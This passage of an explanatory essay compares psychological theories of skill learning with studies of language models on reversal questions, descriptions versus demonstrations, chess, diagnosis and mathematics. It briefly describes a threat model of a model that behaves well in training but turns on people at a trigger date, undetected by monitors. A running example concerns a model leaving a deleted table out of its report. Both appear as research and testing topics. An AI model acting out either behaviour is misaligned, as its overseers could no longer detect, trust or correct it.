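Here h_middle and h_late are the representations of the entity in the question at a middle and a late layer, and λ sets the weight of the second term. This term keeps pulling the middle representation towards the late one after the model has memorised the answer. It uses one fixed pair of layers, so it does not involve hundreds of attempts. Accuracy on chaining questions nearly doubled in the two Qwen models tested, from 9.6% to 18.7% in one of them, and rose by about a fifth in two Llama models. The location of the information seems to matter, although most of the gap remained.

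### When models can use a fact anyway

Facts in the weights are not always this rigid. Models can sometimes answer a new question by association, without using the fact as a person would. Suppose a model has never read that eagles have wings but has read that they are birds and that many other birds have wings. It may still link eagles with wings because eagles resemble those birds. In an experiment with facts of this kind, Lampinen and colleagues found that ordinary models could answer many reversed questions. They did worse when the wrong answers were as closely associated with the question as the right one.

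Association may also explain why the models in Dai and colleagues' study did much better on another type of question. For example, they learned that the protein ALB carries the drug acitretin and that it carries propiolactone, and were then asked which protein carries both. The models answered 77–98% of such questions correctly, probably because they already associated each drug with the protein. A test of whether a model can use a fact should therefore include questions that it cannot answer by association.

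Developers can also have a model write out what follows from each fact, such as its reverse, and add these texts to the training data. Another approach, memorise-then-generalise training, has the model learn facts by rote and then practise using some of them. Adding consequences to the data works only if developers can guess which ones will matter later. Retrieval doesn't require that guess, because the model can work out the consequences when someone needs the fact.

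Written reasoning helps because it can lead the model to a question it has practised. Once the model writes "IGFBP3", its next step is to name a drug that targets IGFBP3, which it has practised doing. Reasoning more than tripled the 7B model's accuracy on chaining questions and helped it more than it helped the smaller models. The strongest current models are much better at reasoning than any of these, so they may well have a smaller gap. But reasoning does not solve every case. To name Aristotle's teacher, a model that has learned the fact only in the direction from Plato to Aristotle has to think of Plato before it can check whether he taught Aristotle.

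These results give the company that wants its model to admit mistakes a reason not to rely on the document-trained model's description of itself. None of the experiments tested a trained disposition, but the company could adapt the four conditions to test one. It could first ask the model directly whether it admits mistakes, then have it write the morning report with and without one of the training documents in the prompt. If the model mentions the deleted table only when the prompt includes the document, it can apply the description but does not do so on its own.

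## How instructions become skills, and whether descriptions change a model's behaviour

People who learn a skill from instructions often start out like the document-trained model, able to say what they should do but barely able to do it. Practice usually makes them able to do it, and psychologists have two main explanations of how. If either also holds for language models, it could help developers decide whether to describe a behaviour to a model before demonstrating it.

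### From facts to direct rules

In 1964 the psychologist Paul Fitts divided skill learning into three stages, and his 1967 textbook with Michael Posner made them widely known. In the cognitive stage, learners work from instructions and often repeat them under their breath. In the associative stage, they get rid of their errors and stop repeating the instructions. In the autonomous stage, they keep getting faster, sometimes for years.

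Anderson (1981) proposed a mechanism for these stages in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*. Learners first store the instructions as facts and look them up at each step, using general problem-solving methods. This is slow, and they have to keep the facts in working memory, so they repeat them. Practice then turns the facts into direct rules for action, a process called knowledge compilation.

Anderson saw the change in a student who was learning to prove that two triangles are congruent, meaning the same shape and size. By one theorem, two triangles are congruent if two sides and the angle between them match. When the student first needed this theorem, he reread it, checked each side and angle separately, and had to work out again some things he had forgotten. After four more problems, two of which used the theorem, he recognised where it applied, as he put it, "right off the top of my head".

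In Anderson's theory, each rule has a condition and an action. Someone dialling an unfamiliar telephone number might use two rules:

1. If you want to dial a number, press its first digit.
2. If you have just pressed a digit, press the next one.

Compilation changes these rules in two ways. The first is composition, which merges rules that a person uses one after the other. "If A, then B" and "if C, then D" become

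if A and (C − B), then B and D,

where C − B means whatever part of C the action B has not already taken care of. The merged telephone rule presses two digits in a row. It doesn't need to check that the first digit has been pressed, because pressing it is now part of the same action. If every use merges neighbouring pairs, a task with 16 steps takes 8 steps the next time, then 4, then 2, then 1.

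The merged rule still requires the person to keep the number in mind. The second change, proceduralization, removes this need by building the number into the rule. If Mary's number is 432-2815, the rule becomes "if you are calling Mary, press 4 and then 3", and eventually a single rule dials the whole number. Anderson reports that he knows some telephone numbers as procedures for dialling them. Such a rule leads only from Mary to the digits, which is consistent with his later experiment on sporting events, where practice gave people an advantage in one direction.

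Anderson also explains why new knowledge should start as facts. Suppose someone tells a gullible child that if he wants something, he can assume it has already happened. If this went straight into his rules for action, he would never try to get anything again. Storing it as a fact lets him notice that it is false and ignore it.

### Practice as a store of past answers

Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, argued that a skill becomes automatic when people remember past answers instead of working them out, so practice need not improve the original method. For example, a child first adds 3 and 4 by counting. Each time, she also stores the problem with its answer, and eventually she remembers "7" before she could finish counting.

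The theory explains why people improve quickly at first and then more slowly. Each stored example is another chance to remember the answer quickly, but the hundredth example adds much less than the second. Logan showed that this leads to a well-known formula for the time a task takes after N attempts:

time = a + bN^(−c)

Here a is the shortest possible time, b is how much a person can improve, and c is how fast they improve. If a is 0.5 seconds, b is 2 seconds and c is 0.5, the first attempt takes 2.5 seconds, the fourth 1.5 and the hundredth 0.7.

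Many theories predict a curve like this, so Logan also tested new problems. He used a task also studied in *Automatizing Alphabet Arithmetic* (Logan and Klapp, 1991), in which people judge whether equations such as A + 2 = C are true. This one is true because C is two letters after A. Beginners count through the alphabet, so they take longer when the number is larger. After 12 sessions with one half of the alphabet, the size of the number made almost no difference to their speed. But in a 13th session with the other half, each extra letter again added about 0.4 seconds. If people had become better at counting through the alphabet, they should also have been faster with the new half.

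Logan acknowledges that poor transfer doesn't rule out every rival theory. A compiled rule for calling Mary wouldn't help with anyone else's number either. But the theories differ about skills such as geometry, where a compiled rule can apply to triangles the student has never seen.

Later experiments supported part of Logan's theory. In 1997 the psychologist Timothy Rickard found that people had completely switched from calculating to remembering by about the 60th time they saw a problem, and that they learned little that helped with other problems. But the formula fitted calculating and remembering separately and did not fit the whole course of practice, which counts against Logan's version. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (*The Role of Examples and Rules*, 1997) accept that good evidence supports a shift from rules to remembered examples, including people's advantage on problems they have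 seen before. People probably use both rules and remembered examples, depending on how often the same problem comes up.

### Training a model to skip its written steps

The closest match to compilation in a language model is training it to give an answer without first writing out its reasoning. In 2024 Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained models on multiplication problems with the working written out. They then removed the working a little at a time, from the beginning, and kept training. If the working has m tokens z₁ to z_m and the first s are gone, the error on question x with answer y is

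−log p(z_{s+1}, …, z_m, y | x).

By the end, s equals m, and the model must answer immediately. With this method, GPT-2 Small could multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. Ordinary training on questions and answers failed beyond four digits.

This looks more like Anderson's account than Logan's. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers, so the model can't have stored an answer for each. It must have learned a method that works on new numbers, although it may have memorised small pieces such as 7 × 8. Merullo and colleagues' results could also reflect a mixture of memorised sums and calculation.

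But people drop the steps naturally as they practise, whereas here the researchers removed them on a schedule. Without such a schedule, practice can even make the written steps longer. This happened with DeepSeek's R1-Zero because nothing in its reward favoured short solutions.

Another technique, context distillation, resembles proceduralization. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic described taking a model with a long prompt that told it how to behave and training it to produce the same probabilities without the prompt. This moved the instruction from the prompt into the weights, much as Mary's number moved from working memory into the rule. The company that wants its model to admit mistakes could likewise collect good admissions that the model makes with the instruction, delete the instruction, and train the model on what is left.

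The comparison fails at the first stage, because a pretrained model doesn't need anyone to state a rule before it learns a skill. It learns to make verbs agree with their subjects from sentences in which they agree, whether or not it has read a grammar book. Fine-tuning on demonstrations also changes the model's behaviour straight away, with no period in which the lesson is only a fact that the model could reject, as the gullible child could. People can also learn some things without a stated rule, including the weather prediction game, so Anderson's stages describe learning from instruction better than learning in general.

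### Descriptions that conflict with demonstrations

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that descriptions alone can change a model's behaviour. They trained models on statements about invented chatbots, such as that one called Pangolin answers in German. When later prompted to respond as Pangolin, a model sometimes answered in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so. This is called out-of-context reasoning, and larger models were better at it.

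In *Tell, Don't Show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) tested what happens when descriptions conflict with demonstrations. They worried about a model that behaves well in all its training examples but has also read that AI systems will turn on people in 2028. Such a model might change its behaviour when that date comes, without writing any reasoning that a monitor could catch.

Their main experiment used Llama-2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta. In the demonstrations, the assistant refused to give advice about injured or infected body parts, starting with "Sorry", and helped with broken objects such as chairs, starting with "Sure". The researchers left some body parts and objects out of the demonstrations and instead wrote statements about how the assistant should respond to questions about them. For example, 200 differently worded statements might say that the assistant should answer questions about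 one of these body parts, while the statements about others said it should refuse.

They then compared this model (M) with one trained only on the demonstrations (D):

shift = log[p_M(Sure) / p_M(Sorry)] − log[p_D(Sure) / p_D(Sorry)]

They reversed the sign when the description said to refuse, so a positive shift always means the model moved towards the description. The shift averaged 0.58 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) over 20 runs, with a margin of error of 0.36.

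Meinke and Evans compare this to the chance of answering "Sure" rising from 1% to 3%. The change is smaller, because 0.58 nats multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which turns 1% into 1.8%. In either case, the model would nearly always follow the demonstrations and refuse.

A second experiment tested whether larger models pay more attention to descriptions. The models learned to write short profiles of teachers from various countries. In some runs, 80% of the European teachers in the demonstrations were men, while separate statements said that nearly all teachers in one particular European country were women. The last column below shows what each shift would do to a model that would otherwise write 20% of the profiles about women:

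| Model | Parameters | Shift in nats | 20% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.4 billion | 0.31 | 25% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 0.18 | 23% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 0.36 | 26% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.52 | 30% |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 1.46 | 52% |
| Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.99 | 40% |

The largest GPT-3 model had over 400 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its shift was less than twice as large. The difference between the two families of models was much larger, perhaps because of how the researchers fine-tuned them. The effect on Llama-2 was also considerable, so the 1.8% in the first experiment partly reflects how likely that model already was to refuse.

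The models did more than match words. Most of the shifts remained, though smaller, when the statements named only a country's largest cities or said "women" where the profiles said "female".

These models are very old, so the study is weak evidence of how strongly current ones respond to descriptions. It is also a hard test because the descriptions and demonstrations conflict, while a developer would normally want them to agree.

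### Descriptions followed by demonstrations

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether training a model on a description of a behaviour makes that behaviour easier to learn afterwards. Abduction means inferring the likeliest explanation of something, such as concluding from a wet lawn that it rained. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three invented chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data described these behaviours but contained no examples of them.

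In the first experiment, the researchers put example answers in the prompt and asked the model for its name. After one or more answers in German, GPT-4o said it was Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when it saw no examples. It could not reliably identify the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini failed with all three.

The second experiment used only Axolotl. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds, on answers in which the share of words beginning with vowels rose from 30–40% in the first round to over 90% in the last. After four rounds, half the words in the model's own answers began with vowels. A model that had not been trained on the descriptions took all seven rounds to reach half. GPT-4o mini again showed no clear benefit from the descriptions.

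It isn't certain that the content of the descriptions made the difference. The comparison model had no extra training, and the descriptions also taught the other model to write shorter answers. A better comparison would be a model trained on equally many descriptions of some unrelated behaviour. The model trained on the descriptions called itself Axolotl most often after the second round, then less and less often, even as its answers became more like Axolotl's. The simpler explanation, which Imran and colleagues suggest, is that later training made the model forget earlier training, though the pattern also resembles a learner who no longer repeats the instructions once she has the skill.

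Developers now train models on descriptions first on a much larger scale. In model spec midtraining, for example, they train a model on documents about its intended behaviour before training it on demonstrations. If the GPT-4o result holds more widely, the company could train its model on documents about admitting mistakes and then need fewer chats in which an assistant admits them. But Meinke and Evans's results suggest that it should also check its other training data, because the documents may have little effect if thousands of chats show an assistant ignoring its own errors.

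### Whether text can teach a procedure

Anderson's theory has also led some researchers to conclude that language models can't properly learn procedures. In *InvestPhilBench*, Chen and Qu (2026) tested whether models can follow the methods of well-known investors. Warren Buffett's method, for instance, has six steps in order, and the first is to reject any company in a business he doesn't understand. Buffett has said that he doesn't understand the drug industry, so a model judging a drug company as he would should stop at the first step. Chen and Qu argue that text is "a declarative medium" and that training on text alone cannot supply the practice that compilation requires.

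Training on text can give a model practice with feedback. When a text contains a worked sum, the model has to predict each digit before seeing it, and the training program then corrects the error. GPT-2 Small learned to multiply long numbers from text alone, and Ruis and colleagues found that models draw on code and worked examples when they calculate a slope. In Anderson's theory, knowledge is declarative if a person has to look it up and interpret it, whether or not it came from a book. Many current models have also practised through reinforcement learning.

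Chen and Qu's results are less clear than the theory suggests. In an early version of their test, models scored 16 percentage points lower on questions about an investor's full method than on questions about the investor's principles, but newer models showed no drop on the same overall score. A stricter measure that checks each step still showed problems. The best models scored about 0.77 out of 1 when they set out a method and 0.57 to 0.62 when they applied one to a new case. Chen and Qu describe these results as preliminary.

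Stating Buffett's steps is a declarative task, like reciting chess maxims, so a low score there may just mean that the model doesn't know the steps. The lower scores on new cases are better evidence that the model has trouble using a procedure. But they may also come from gaps in its knowledge of the method or too little practice on similar cases, and more text could help with both.

### Agents' written "procedural memory"

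People who build agents use "procedural memory" in almost the opposite sense from psychologists. Leung, Shen and Ye (2026), in *Procedural Memory for Language Agents*, use the term for any knowledge of how to do a task. They accept that a model may hold such knowledge in its weights, but recommend writing it down in a form that people can inspect and change.

In one example from the video game Minecraft, a player needs diamonds to make a diamond axe, an iron pickaxe to mine the diamonds, iron to make the pickaxe, and so on. A language model reads the game's wiki and recipe files and turns them into a chart of goals and what each one requires. When the agent playing the game gets a task, a program finds the relevant part of the chart, converts it to ordinary sentences and puts them in the prompt.

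This may well help an agent plan, but in Anderson's terms the agent is still at the first stage, where it has to read and interpret the instructions every time. H.M. got better at tracing a star without remembering that he had done it before. An agent with a chart is the reverse case, because it has a written record but no skill that improves with use, unless someone also trains the model. We should therefore expect it to fail like someone working from a manual, who may not find the right page or may ignore the instructions on it.

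Krishnan (2025), in *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents*, measured the first kind of failure. The agent's memory contained 78 records of household tasks carried out in a text-based simulation. A search program had to find records that used the same procedure as a new task. For example, a record of washing an apple and putting it in a cabinet would be useful for washing a salt shaker and putting it in a drawer. The score is 100% if all the useful records that the program finds come before the useless ones:

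| Search method | Familiar objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| Full records with summaries | 84% | 59% |
| Matching of key terms (BM25) | 82% | 47% |
| Summaries that leave out the objects | 75% | 67% |

Most of these methods turn each text into a list of numbers and look for the closest match. Krishnan argues that the list is largely an average over the words, so it loses much of their order. "Take the apple, then heat it" and "heat the apple, then take it" get nearly the same list, while naming a different object can change it a lot.

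The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 18 tasks of each kind, the memory held fewer useful records for the tasks with new objects, and the language model that judged usefulness often disagreed with people. But the pattern makes sense for a search that relies heavily on object names.

The fall from 84% to 59% on new objects occurred in the agent's search of its records. The benchmark tested only that search, so the agent never acted. A habit tied to its cue could produce a similar fall, but developers would need to train the agent on more varied tasks to fix it. Here, rewriting the records without the objects removed much of the problem. Developers can also read these records and correct or delete a bad one, which is much harder to do with a habit in the weights.

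## Chunking in experts and pattern knowledge in models

Practice makes people faster and changes what they notice. A chess master sees a handful of familiar groups of pieces where a beginner sees two dozen separate ones. Psychologists call each group a chunk because the expert recognises and remembers it as one unit. If a language model's skill depends on something similar, the model should do well on problems made of familiar patterns and much worse on problems that lack them.

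### Five seconds at the chessboard

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters think of better moves than weaker players do, but don't consider more of them. After looking at a board with 25 pieces for five seconds, the masters he studied could typically put 23 or 24 of them back in the right places from memory.

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated this test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. On positions from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the researchers put the pieces on random squares, all three did worse than the beginner had done on the real positions. The master remembered no more than the others, so the master did not simply have a better memory.

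Chase and Simon's explanation was that short-term memory holds only about seven items, but an item can be a whole group of pieces. A master who stores a king and the pawns in front of it as one item has room for many more pieces.

The researchers timed the players to find where one chunk ended and the next began. When players copied a position they could still see, they placed a few pieces quickly after each glance, rarely more than two seconds apart. When they worked from memory, they also placed pieces in quick bursts, with longer pauses between bursts. Pieces in the same burst often defended each other or stood side by side, while pieces on either side of a pause were related only slightly more often than would be expected by chance. Of the master's 77 chunks, 60 belonged to three common types, including chains of pawns.

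The master also recognised four of nine extra positions as coming from particular games he knew. This hardly helped him, since he remembered 83% of the pieces in those positions and 79% in the others. His advantage came from patterns that many games share.

The master's chunks were larger, as expected, but he also recalled more of them, about 7.7 per position compared with the beginner's 5.3. These numbers should have been equal if everyone's short-term memory holds the same number of chunks, as the theory assumes. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might organise his chunks into larger groups, or fill some gaps from his general knowledge of chess.

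### Templates and the small advantage on random boards

Chase and Simon tested only three players on a few random boards each, so they could easily have missed a small difference. In 1996 Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon reviewed later experiments and found that stronger players usually keep a slight advantage even on random positions. Chunking theory can explain this, because someone who knows tens of thousands of patterns will find a few of them on almost any board.

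Gobet and Simon compared human players with a computer simulation in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, and their results supported the usual estimate that a master knows about 50,000 chunks. They also found that players remember normal positions less well when they are mirrored. A chunk therefore seems to include the squares that the pieces stand on, so the same group of pieces is less familiar on the other side of the board.

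Gobet and Simon also proposed a newer version of the theory, in which patterns that a player meets often grow into templates. A template has a fixed core, such as the pawns typical of a certain opening, and slots for details that vary, such as where a knight stands. The player can fill the slots within seconds, which would explain how a master remembers so much more than a few groups of four pieces. Templates also link a position to plans and likely moves, so recognising one gives the player an idea of what to do.

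### When a familiar solution hides a better one

Recognising a pattern can also stop an expert from seeing a better solution, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. In 2008 Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet showed it with chess problems that had two solutions. One was a famous way to force checkmate in five moves, and the other was less familiar but took only three.

Many strong players found the famous solution and missed the short one. They said they were looking for something quicker, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. When the researchers changed the position so that the famous solution no longer worked, equally strong players found the short one. The first group was therefore skilled enough to find it, but the familiar pattern had kept them from seeing it.

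The effect lowered players' performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker, roughly the gap between a master and an ordinary club player. But the best players were affected least, so expertise does not simply make people more rigid.

The psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki described two kinds of expert in 1986. Routine experts solve familiar problems quickly and accurately. Adaptive experts also understand why their methods work, so they can change them when a problem is unusual. Skilled abacus users are often routine experts. They calculate extremely fast but may not be able to explain the steps or apply them to anything else. Hatano and Inagaki thought that people were more likely to become adaptive experts if their problems varied and they had time to experiment.

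### Language models on familiar and random boards

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested whether language models also depend on familiar positions. They used 1,500 positions, 500 of each of these kinds:

- Familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
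- Altered positions came from playing ten random moves for each side from the start of a game. None was in the database.
- Random positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

The models had to suggest the best move. A chess program, Stockfish, then valued the position before and after it in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn:

loss = min(max(0, value before − value after), 1,000)

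For example, a move that turns an advantage of 50 centipawns into a disadvantage of 100 has a loss of 150. An illegal move counts as 1,000. Pleiss and colleagues consider illegal moves their best evidence, because the rules are the same on every board. The models made them in these shares of positions:

| Model | Familiar | Altered | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest reasoning setting | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
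| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest reasoning setting | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

The GPT-5 rows count moves written as pairs of squares, such as "e2e4", while the other rows use standard chess notation. The notation did not change the overall pattern.

The models' play and the master's memory both got much worse when the familiar patterns disappeared. People who can't rely on their chunks can still work from the rules of chess, but the models often failed to apply even those when they did little reasoning.

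Reasoning helped GPT-5 on every kind of position. Its average loss fell from about 51 to 12 centipawns on familiar positions and from about 846 to 299 on random ones. The improvement was proportionally larger on familiar positions, so the loss on random ones went from about 16 times as large to about 25 times. Pleiss and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning mainly amplifies what a model has memorised.

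That conclusion depends on comparing ratios. With reasoning, the absolute difference between the two losses shrank from about 795 centipawns to 287. A ratio can also become very large just because play on familiar positions is nearly perfect. Reasoning reduced the loss most on the altered positions, by 85%, although none of them was in the database. If reasoning only helped the model retrieve positions it had memorised, the loss should have fallen most on the familiar ones.

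### Why the random boards were harder

The random positions were also harder for reasons unrelated to familiarity. In 54% of them, the player to move was in check, meaning that the king was under attack and the player had to respond immediately, compared with 0.4% of the familiar positions. The rules don't change when a player is in check, but far fewer moves are legal. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made an illegal move in 21.9% of the random positions where it was in check and 0.9% of the other random positions. The other models also struggled when they were not in check. In those positions, the older GPT-4o, for example, made illegal moves in 32.7% of altered positions and 51.7% of random ones.

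Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that learned by playing against itself, also played some kinds of position worse than others. It never made an illegal move, but its average loss ranged from about 4 centipawns on one kind of position to 54 on another, a ratio of about 14. GPT-5's ratio with minimal reasoning was similar, at 16, so its larger loss on random boards need not come mainly from a lack of memorised positions.

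Another problem with Claude's score is that the researchers limited its answers to 1,024 tokens. Claude ran out of space on 200 of the 500 random positions because it started reasoning in ordinary text before giving a move, and the researchers counted nearly all of these unfinished answers as illegal moves. Excluding them lowers its illegal-move rate from 72.0% to 54.3%, though the positions where it ran out of space may not have been typical.

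Nobody has tested people on the same boards. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which chess players looked for checks on boards that used letters instead of the usual symbols. The players were slower but still made errors less than 1% of the time. That suggests people can apply the rules to an unfamiliar display, but the experiment didn't test how well they choose moves on random boards. A fair comparison would also have to give people the position as a line of text, as the models received it. In this notation, "r1b2rk1" is one row of the board: a rook, an empty square, a bishop, two empty squares, a rook, a king and another empty square. Most people would find it hard to spot a check from eight such rows without drawing the board.

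Newer models have replaced all of these, so the study is better evidence of a weakness in quick answers than of what the best models can do now.

### Chunks and tokens

A person's chunks grow with experience and depend on what the elements do together, such as chess pieces defending a king. A language model's tokens also combine smaller elements into units, but developers set them before training, usually with a program that merges characters that often occur together in text. The tokens then stay the same as the model learns.

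Tokenization can still affect the results. A common row of pieces may be one or two tokens, while a random row may be split into many small tokens that the model has rarely seen together. Pleiss and colleagues did not test how much of the difference this explains.

A much smaller model shows that multi-character tokens are not necessary for pattern knowledge. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) built KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter model that treats every character as a separate token. Tang trained it on about 13 million positions, nearly all from chess puzzles, each paired with the best move. If KinGPT recognises groups of pieces, it must have learned them in its weights.

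On 600 positions from new puzzles that require checkmate in one to three moves, KinGPT chose a correct move 84.6% of the time. ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter model whose training included chess games, puzzles and websites, did so 27.9% of the time. On a wider range of new puzzles, KinGPT scored 70.3%, compared with 53.6% for the 4-billion-parameter C1-4B. The second comparison is less exact because the two models were tested on different samples of puzzles.

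Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the impressive scores of chess-trained language models. The results show that a high puzzle score is poor evidence of a general understanding of chess, since KinGPT, a tiny model trained only on puzzles, can get one. But Tang had removed the test positions from KinGPT's training data, so it did not just look up answers. The model may use patterns much as a master does, recognising a familiar arrangement in a new position and choosing the move that usually goes with it.

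The kind of training position seemed to matter too. A version of KinGPT trained only on games between chess programs chose the right move in 2.2% of the puzzle positions, and 28.3% of its moves were legal. However, it trained on about 55,000 positions instead of 13 million, so the cause could be too little variety or too little data.

Tang also used a separate program to check moves against the rules. A general model called RedPajama produced a legal move in only 19.3% of positions, or 50.8% when given ten attempts at each. It reached 95.3% when the program rejected its illegal moves and listed the legal ones. Where developers can write down the rules exactly, a program like this may be more reliable than more training.

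### Diagnosing the disease that a case resembles

The Einstellung effect has also inspired a medical test of language models. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. The first description in each pair fits one disease. The second differs only in a few important details, which make a different disease the correct diagnosis.

The main measure is the bias trap rate. Among the pairs where a model gets the first description right, it is the share where the model gives the same diagnosis for the second:

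| Model | First description correct | Both correct | Bias trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |

GPT-5 therefore diagnosed the first description correctly in about 54 of every 100 pairs. For the second description in those 54 pairs, it kept the old diagnosis in 28, correctly changed it in 16 and gave another wrong answer in 10. In over 35% of its errors, its reasoning included none of the changed details. Models had particular trouble with diseases such as pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, which shares symptoms with much more common conditions such as flu and anxiety.

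This looks like the Einstellung effect, but we cannot tell from the test whether the familiar diagnosis blocked the right one. Bilalić and his colleagues showed such blocking in chess players by removing the famous solution, after which the players saw the other one. The equivalent test for a model would put the decisive details in a case that did not otherwise resemble the first disease. A model that still failed might simply not know what those details mean. Chen and colleagues also chose cases in which two diseases were almost equally likely, which probably explains why the models often got even the first description wrong. Four physicians approved 96.1% of a sample of the pairs, but the main results include no scores for physicians making the diagnoses themselves.

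Chen and colleagues found that larger models in one family, Qwen3, fell into the trap less often. The rate was 54.2% with 14 billion parameters, 43.5% with 32 billion and 43.3% with 235 billion. These results don't support their argument that stronger models have stronger expectations and so fall into the trap more often. In chess, too, the strongest players were the least affected.

A more deliberate procedure lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's trap rate from 43.5% to 38.3%. The researchers had the model list the facts of the case separately from its first guesses, then identify what evidence would be missing if each diagnosis were true. Adding records of earlier solved cases lowered the rate further, to 33.8%.

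### Mathematical problems that nobody had solved

Language models can sometimes do more than repeat patterns from their training, though the chess and medical results alone might suggest otherwise. In 2026, AI found mathematical solutions that nobody had found before, so these solutions cannot have been in the training data.

The best-known example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November 2026 with the company's internal Claude models. OpenAI had given a model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them in October. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%.

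A narrower version of the claim is that models solve new problems only by finding counterexamples or applying known techniques. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) described most AI results in roughly this way in August, before the results above. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's release, or 21%.

Known techniques do play a part. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, he writes, "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions "deeply creative" and says that human mathematicians, too, are said to have only a few tricks that they reuse.

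Using a known trick is compatible with chunking theory. But the model used Sauer's trick in a context far from the one where he had developed it, whereas a chess player's chunk becomes less useful even when the same pattern appears on the opposite side of the board. The model's use of the trick is closer to what Hatano and Inagaki meant by adaptive expertise.

The mathematics and chess results are compatible because the models worked under very different conditions. When Claude gave a legal move within the limit, its answer was typically about 119 tokens long. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each of OpenAI's mathematical results took between 1 and 20 million tokens. Those results also leave out the model's failures on most of the 4,000 problems, whereas the chess score counts every position. Pleiss and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to subjects in which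 developers have given models a lot of extra training.

### What chunking theory still predicts

Chunking theory is most useful for predicting a model's quick answers. The model should do better when a problem contains familiar patterns, even if the exact problem is new to it, but a familiar appearance may lead it to miss an unusual detail. The theory does not predict how much a model can work out with long reasoning. It also gives no reason to expect illegal moves, since people can still follow the rules when their chunks are useless.

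If most of the overnight reports a model has seen list only completed tasks, a log full of completed tasks may lead it to write the usual report and leave out the fact that it deleted a table. The company that wants its model to admit mistakes could test this with pairs of logs that are identical except that the model deletes a table in one of them. It should also put the same deletion in a log that looks nothing like a routine one. A model that reports the deletion only in the unusual log can recognise a mistake worth reporting, but the familiar pattern keeps it from doing so in the routine log. More training examples of routine nights with one serious mistake might then help. If the model leaves out the deletion in both logs, the familiar pattern is probably not the main problem, and the company would need to check whether the model recognises the deletion as a mistake at all.

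## Rote learning, conceptual learning and teaching models reasons

Hatano and Inagaki's adaptive experts can change a method because they understand why it works. Teachers often explain the reasons behind a method, hoping to give pupils the same flexibility. Some AI developers now similarly train models on both examples of good behavior and the reasons for it. This seems to help in unfamiliar situations, but it is hard to tell whether the models have understood the reasons or have benefited in some simpler way.

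### Explanations that helped when the task changed

In 1908 the psychologist Charles Judd described an experiment in which boys threw darts at a target under water. Light bends when it leaves water, so the target was not where it appeared to be. One group of boys first had a lesson on this effect, called refraction. With the target 12 inches deep, the two groups did about equally well, since both still needed practice at throwing. When Judd moved the target to a depth of 4 inches, the boys who had had the lesson adjusted quickly, while the others kept making large errors.

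Some geometry shows why the old habit failed. Suppose a boy looks down at the water at 45 degrees. Light from the target travels through the water at only about 32 degrees from the vertical, so a dart that goes straight along his line of sight lands beyond the target by

error = d × (tan 45° − tan 32°) ≈ 0.37d,

where d is the depth. The error is about 4.5 inches at a depth of 12 inches and 1.5 inches at a depth of 4. A boy who has learned to aim 4.5 inches short will now miss by 3 inches. The lesson doesn't give him the right correction, but it does tell him that he needs a smaller one in shallower water.

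Judd published few details of his results. In 1941 Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder repeated the experiment with air guns. They found a smaller benefit from the explanation, and it already appeared at the first depth.

The psychologist George Katona described similar results in 1940 with a card trick. The performer deals the top card face up, moves the next card to the bottom of the pack, deals the next one face up, and so on. The dealt cards have to be alternately red and black. With four red and four black cards, the pack must start in this order:

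red, red, black, red, red, black, black, black

Some people memorised the order. Others learned to work it out, by writing down the colours of the cards dealt on the first pass and leaving a gap for each card that goes to the bottom:

red, __, black, __, red, __, black, __

They then filled the gaps by following the same procedure on the next pass. People who had learned the method did better at new versions of the trick, such as those with a different number of cards. When Ernest Hilgard and colleagues repeated the experiment with high-school students in 1953, the memorisers learned the original trick faster and remembered it about as well the next day, but did worse on new versions.

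A test that closely resembles the training may fail to show whether someone has understood the material, because the memorised order works for eight cards.

### Right answers from wrong rules

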